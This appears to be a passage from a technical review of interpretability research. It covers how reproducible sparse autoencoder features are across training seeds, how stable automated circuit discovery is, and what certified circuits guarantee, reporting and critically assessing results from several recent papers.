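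### Matching the features of two SAEs

An SAE rebuilds each activation by adding up a few directions from its dictionary, each multiplied by a coefficient. The encoder computes the coefficients, and the decoder holds the directions. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared difference between the sum and the original activation.

An SAE's dictionary usually has far more directions than the activation has dimensions, so without a limit on how many directions it uses, the SAE could rebuild any activation in infinitely many ways. Some SAEs add an L1 penalty on the sum of the coefficients, while TopK SAEs keep the k largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. Even with these limits, training can produce many different dictionaries, depending partly on the starting directions.

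The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so researchers have to pair them up before comparing two SAEs. The usual method, the Hungarian algorithm, gives each feature one partner and makes the total cosine similarity as large as possible. Suppose features 1 and 2 in one SAE have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.85 with feature 3 in the other, and 0.8 and 0.1 with feature 4. Features 1 and 2 are both closest to feature 3, but the algorithm pairs 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, because the total is then 1.65 instead of 1.0.

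Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this matching once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the starting weights. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. For two SAEs with 131,000 features each on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

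Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description of it scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A good description alone is weak evidence that a feature is genuine, since features from random networks can also have good descriptions. But if this one is genuine, anyone who trained only the second SAE would probably have missed it.

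Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

### Why larger dictionaries agree less

Small dictionaries agree much better. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used an SAE with just 15 features to sort the sentences that a reasoning model writes while it works on a problem. They trained it from five seeds, and on average 93 percent of the features matched between two runs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compared dictionaries of different sizes on one network, Google's Gemini text-embedding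 model:

| Dictionary size | Share matched across seeds | Number matched |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | about 470 |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | about 3,560 |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | about 17,900 |

As the dictionary grew, the number of matched features rose almost fortyfold, but their share fell because the number of unmatched features grew by an even larger factor. The largest dictionary had about 17,400 more matched features than the smallest, and about 14,900 more unmatched ones.

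Peng and colleagues explain the differences between runs in a way that is much more favourable to SAEs than Paulo and Belrose's conclusion. They assume that the network builds each activation from a few items on a fixed list of "atomic" features. They prove that a good dictionary too small for the whole list must still contain every feature whose frequency is larger than a constant times the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit. Common features should therefore appear in every run, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for rare ones, so those can differ between runs.

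The theory also predicts that features in a small dictionary will reappear in larger ones. About 73 percent of the directions in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries, up to 131,072 features. That is impressive, but it doesn't establish that the unmatched features are also on the list. A more direct test would check whether the features unique to each of two 32,768-feature dictionaries turn up in a much larger one.

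### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Comparing two runs can't distinguish a feature that recurs half the time from one that almost never does. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, trained on the same layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. About 52 percent of the features were stable and 10 percent were unstable.

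To see which features matter, the researchers removed some of them from the SAE's reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction and modestly worsened GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

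Instability is also fairly predictable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a classifier that uses six simple statistics to predict whether a feature will recur. It still works on larger models and a different model family.

One possible reason for the instability is that the network uses a whole plane, while the SAE has to represent it with particular directions. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle in a plane, and an SAE can use three directions there, with non-negative coefficients. One run might learn directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300. Both can reconstruct every point on the circle from at most two directions. For the point at 60 degrees, the first run adds its directions at 0 and 120 degrees, while the second uses a single direction. For the point at 0 degrees, the first run uses a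 single direction, while the second adds its directions at 60 and 300 degrees.

Neither run is better on average, because the circle is evenly filled and rotating all three directions together doesn't change the average result. But the closest directions in the two runs are 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5, too low to count as a match. A researcher who compares individual directions will therefore find complete disagreement, even though both runs found the same plane.

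The researchers tested this explanation on artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable features from one seed occupied much the same subspace as those from another. But this subspace was large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (59 to 65 percent), compared with about 80 percent for the stable features. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal anyway. The researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises in this way.

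They also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. On the trained network, many features remained stable over a wide range of matching thresholds. On the random one, stable features largely disappeared, although automated descriptions of its features could still score highly. Agreement between seeds is therefore some evidence that training gave the activations a structure that SAEs can find repeatedly. It doesn't show whether the network uses a given feature.

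### How to increase agreement without changing the network

Researchers can raise the agreement just by choosing a different SAE. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares an SAE that has an L1 penalty with a TopK SAE that uses about the same number of features at a time:

| SAE | Stable features | Unstable features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
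| TopK | 52% | 9.8% | 89% |

The L1 version is far more consistent across seeds but reconstructs GPT-2's activations less accurately, so someone who judged the two only by consistency would prefer the less accurate one.

A penalty on the SAE's weights can have an even larger effect. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that the penalty raised the share of strictly shared features on Pythia-70M from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. Pythia-70M itself did not change, so the increase can't mean that its features became more real.

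Much of the increase comes from a smaller denominator. The 35 percent counts only features that remained after training, and in one setting the penalty left 1,699 of 16,384. Thirty-five percent of those is about 600 features, while 2 percent of the full dictionary is about 330, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentage. The researchers suspect that a smaller dictionary with no penalty would learn similar features, but they didn't test this.

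The surviving features did seem more useful. Adding one to the model's activity shifted its text towards the expected topic 13.0 percent of the time, compared with 6.3 percent without the penalty. But the 13.0 percent figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features, for which the researchers couldn't get a valid description. If those count as failures, the rate falls to 8 percent.

Starting every SAE from the same weights can also produce agreement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used a single seed for all the SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection. Other researchers had used that collection to match features between adjacent layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably helped.

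### Do matched features do the same thing?

The percentages so far mostly depend on whether two features have similar directions, but features can also be compared by their activity. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) makes both comparisons on the same SAEs, trained on the tiny language model TinyStories-1M, using a threshold of 0.7 for each. About 1 percent of the features matched by decoder direction, while 29 to 31 percent matched by the correlation between their activity.

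A more demanding test is whether deleting matched features changes the network's output in the same way. Li (2026) ran this test on two image-recognition networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li removed a feature's contribution from one layer and recorded how the output changed, then repeated this with the matching feature from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

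| Network and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

The test was hard to pass by chance. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE's directions were left random, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches between trained features. Matching across seeds therefore finds features with the same effect, though how often it does so depends heavily on the network, the layer and the dictionary size.

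A close direction was not enough. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed. The reason is easiest to see at the edited layer, where the relative error between the two contributions is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ measures how similarly the features' activity varies across the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions and strengths are identical but ρ is 0.8, the error is 0.4, above the limit of 0.25. With the most favourable r, the error is 1 − (cρ)², so cρ must be at least 0.87 for a pair to pass. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold, can't pass at this layer even if they are active on exactly the same inputs. This error also correctly predicted the result at the network's output for about 99 percent of pairs.

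Li's results also limit what a shared subspace can explain. If the second SAE had merely divided the same subspace differently, some combination of its features might replace an unmatched feature from the first. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to the contribution of each feature from the first. In each setting, at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weakly matched pairs passed. Two SAEs can span the same subspace without having the same features to delete, because each feature activates under its own conditions.

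### Taking apart the weights instead

SAEs describe a network's activations, so their instability might be specific to activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the weights instead. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. The method trains the pieces so that only a few matter for any given input. Removing any combination of the others should barely change the output, even if an adversary picks the most damaging combination.

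They compared runs of the method from different seeds on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. On average, a piece's input direction had a cosine of 0.52 with its best match in another run, and its output direction had a cosine of 0.48. Both figures were about 0.13 before training. For whole pieces, the average was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. This figure is lower because the cosine between two pieces is the product of the cosines between their input and output directions, and 0.52 times 0.48 is about 0.25.

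Transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation, were much more consistent, scoring 0.81 when trained to reproduce each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained them to preserve the whole model's predictions, the score fell to 0.44. Here too, the less consistent tool was more accurate, as the parameter method preserved the model's predictions better than the usual transcoders did at the same sparsity.

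Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. Neural networks may be easy to train because many different settings of the weights work well, and they think a trained network may likewise have many equally good decompositions. Other things being equal, they would still like their method to give the same answer across seeds, but they consider faithfulness to the network's mechanisms more important.

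### Why automated circuit discovery is unstable

Tools that search for circuits can also return different circuits for the same trained network. A typical tool estimates how much each connection affects the output on a set of prompts, averages the estimates, and keeps the connections with the highest scores. Researchers often compare the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 80 score 80/120, or about 0.67.

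Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found several causes of this instability. They measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts from a task that involves naming a recipient. Even these exact effects varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Faster methods that estimate the effects from gradients added more error, and the final selection of connections turned small changes in the scores into large changes in the circuit.

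Suppose an analysis tool must select one of two connections for a circuit. Their true average effects are 0.50 and 0.49, and each effect varies independently across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. If each run samples 100 prompts, the weaker connection is selected about 44 percent of the time. With 10,000 prompts, this falls to about 8 percent. The selected circuit can therefore differ between runs even though the network and the true ranking of the connections stay the same.

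More data should therefore help, and *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) confirms this for image-recognition transformers, whose circuits became steadily more stable as the number of images grew. Better estimates can also help. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a modified scoring method called CEAP gave more similar circuits across samples of 1,000 prompts than the standard method did, and these circuits matched the model's behaviour about as well.

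Some of the variation may come from the network itself. *Demystifying Variance* also finds that differently worded templates for the same task activate different circuits, so a tool that returned the same circuit for every template would miss a real difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that several circuits are partial views of one mechanism.

Using more prompts won't remove disagreements that come from the researcher's choices, such as how to delete a connection or where to set the threshold. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tests many defensible combinations of these choices on one model and one task. The resulting circuits differed considerably, with an instability score of 0.27, but random circuits of the same size scored 0.42, so the tool was picking up some information about the network. The paper rejects the idea that random seeds are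 the main problem.

*CIRCUS* (2026) proposes using this disagreement to sort connections into core, contingent and noise, based on how often each one appears across many settings. But the counts depend on which settings the researcher includes, and ten nearly identical settings would make almost every connection look like core.

Conclusions about a circuit as a whole can be more stable than its parts. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds circuits from SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and uses them to change the model's behaviour. When the circuits were built from different samples of examples, their connections had Jaccard scores of 0.58 to 0.77, but the directions computed from the circuits had cosSimilarities of 0.90 to 0.97. Each direction is an average over many features, so replacing a few of them changes it little. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports something similar in networks trained to solve physics equations.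 Matched SAE features had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but the measured localisation of their causal effects stayed stable when the researchers retrained the networks.

### Circuits with a guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, keep only the parts of a circuit that provably don't depend on a few particular examples. For image recognition, their method works like this:

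1. Start with a set of images of one class, such as crocodiles, and delete each image with a probability of 60 percent.
2. Run an ordinary circuit-discovery tool on the remaining images.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the tool includes each neuron.
4. Keep a neuron if the tool would almost certainly include it more than 95 percent of the time, exclude it if the tool would leave it out that often, and otherwise make no decision.

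The guarantee follows from the deletions. If someone replaces one image, the replacement is missing from 60 percent of the random subsets and can't affect the results there. It can therefore lower a neuron's inclusion rate by at most 40 percentage points, from 95 to 55 percent, which is still a majority. With two replacements, both are missing only 36 percent of the time, so the rate could drop to 31 percent and the guarantee fails.

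Anani and colleagues describe the circuit as provably unchanged by such an edit, but their argument guarantees only that the majority decision on each neuron stays the same. If one new image made the tool drop a neuron whenever that image was present, the neuron's inclusion rate would be at most 60 percent. A fresh analysis with the 95 percent rule would then leave that neuron undecided.

In practice, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 reruns with different seeds. But the guarantee doesn't cover a change of discovery tool, and it doesn't show that the circuit is correct, because a tool that ignored the images and always returned the same hundred neurons would also satisfy it.

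Evidence of correctness has to come from other tests, whose results are mixed. On three language tasks, certified circuits in GPT-2 small matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary circuits with 38 to 75 percent fewer connections. On ImageNet photographs, certified circuits reached 95 percent accuracy, compared with 83 percent for ordinary circuits and 78 percent for the full network. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the method removes misleading neurons. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100 percent on crocodiles. A circuit that faithfully described the network would also reproduce its mistakes, so its accuracy would be close to 78 percent.
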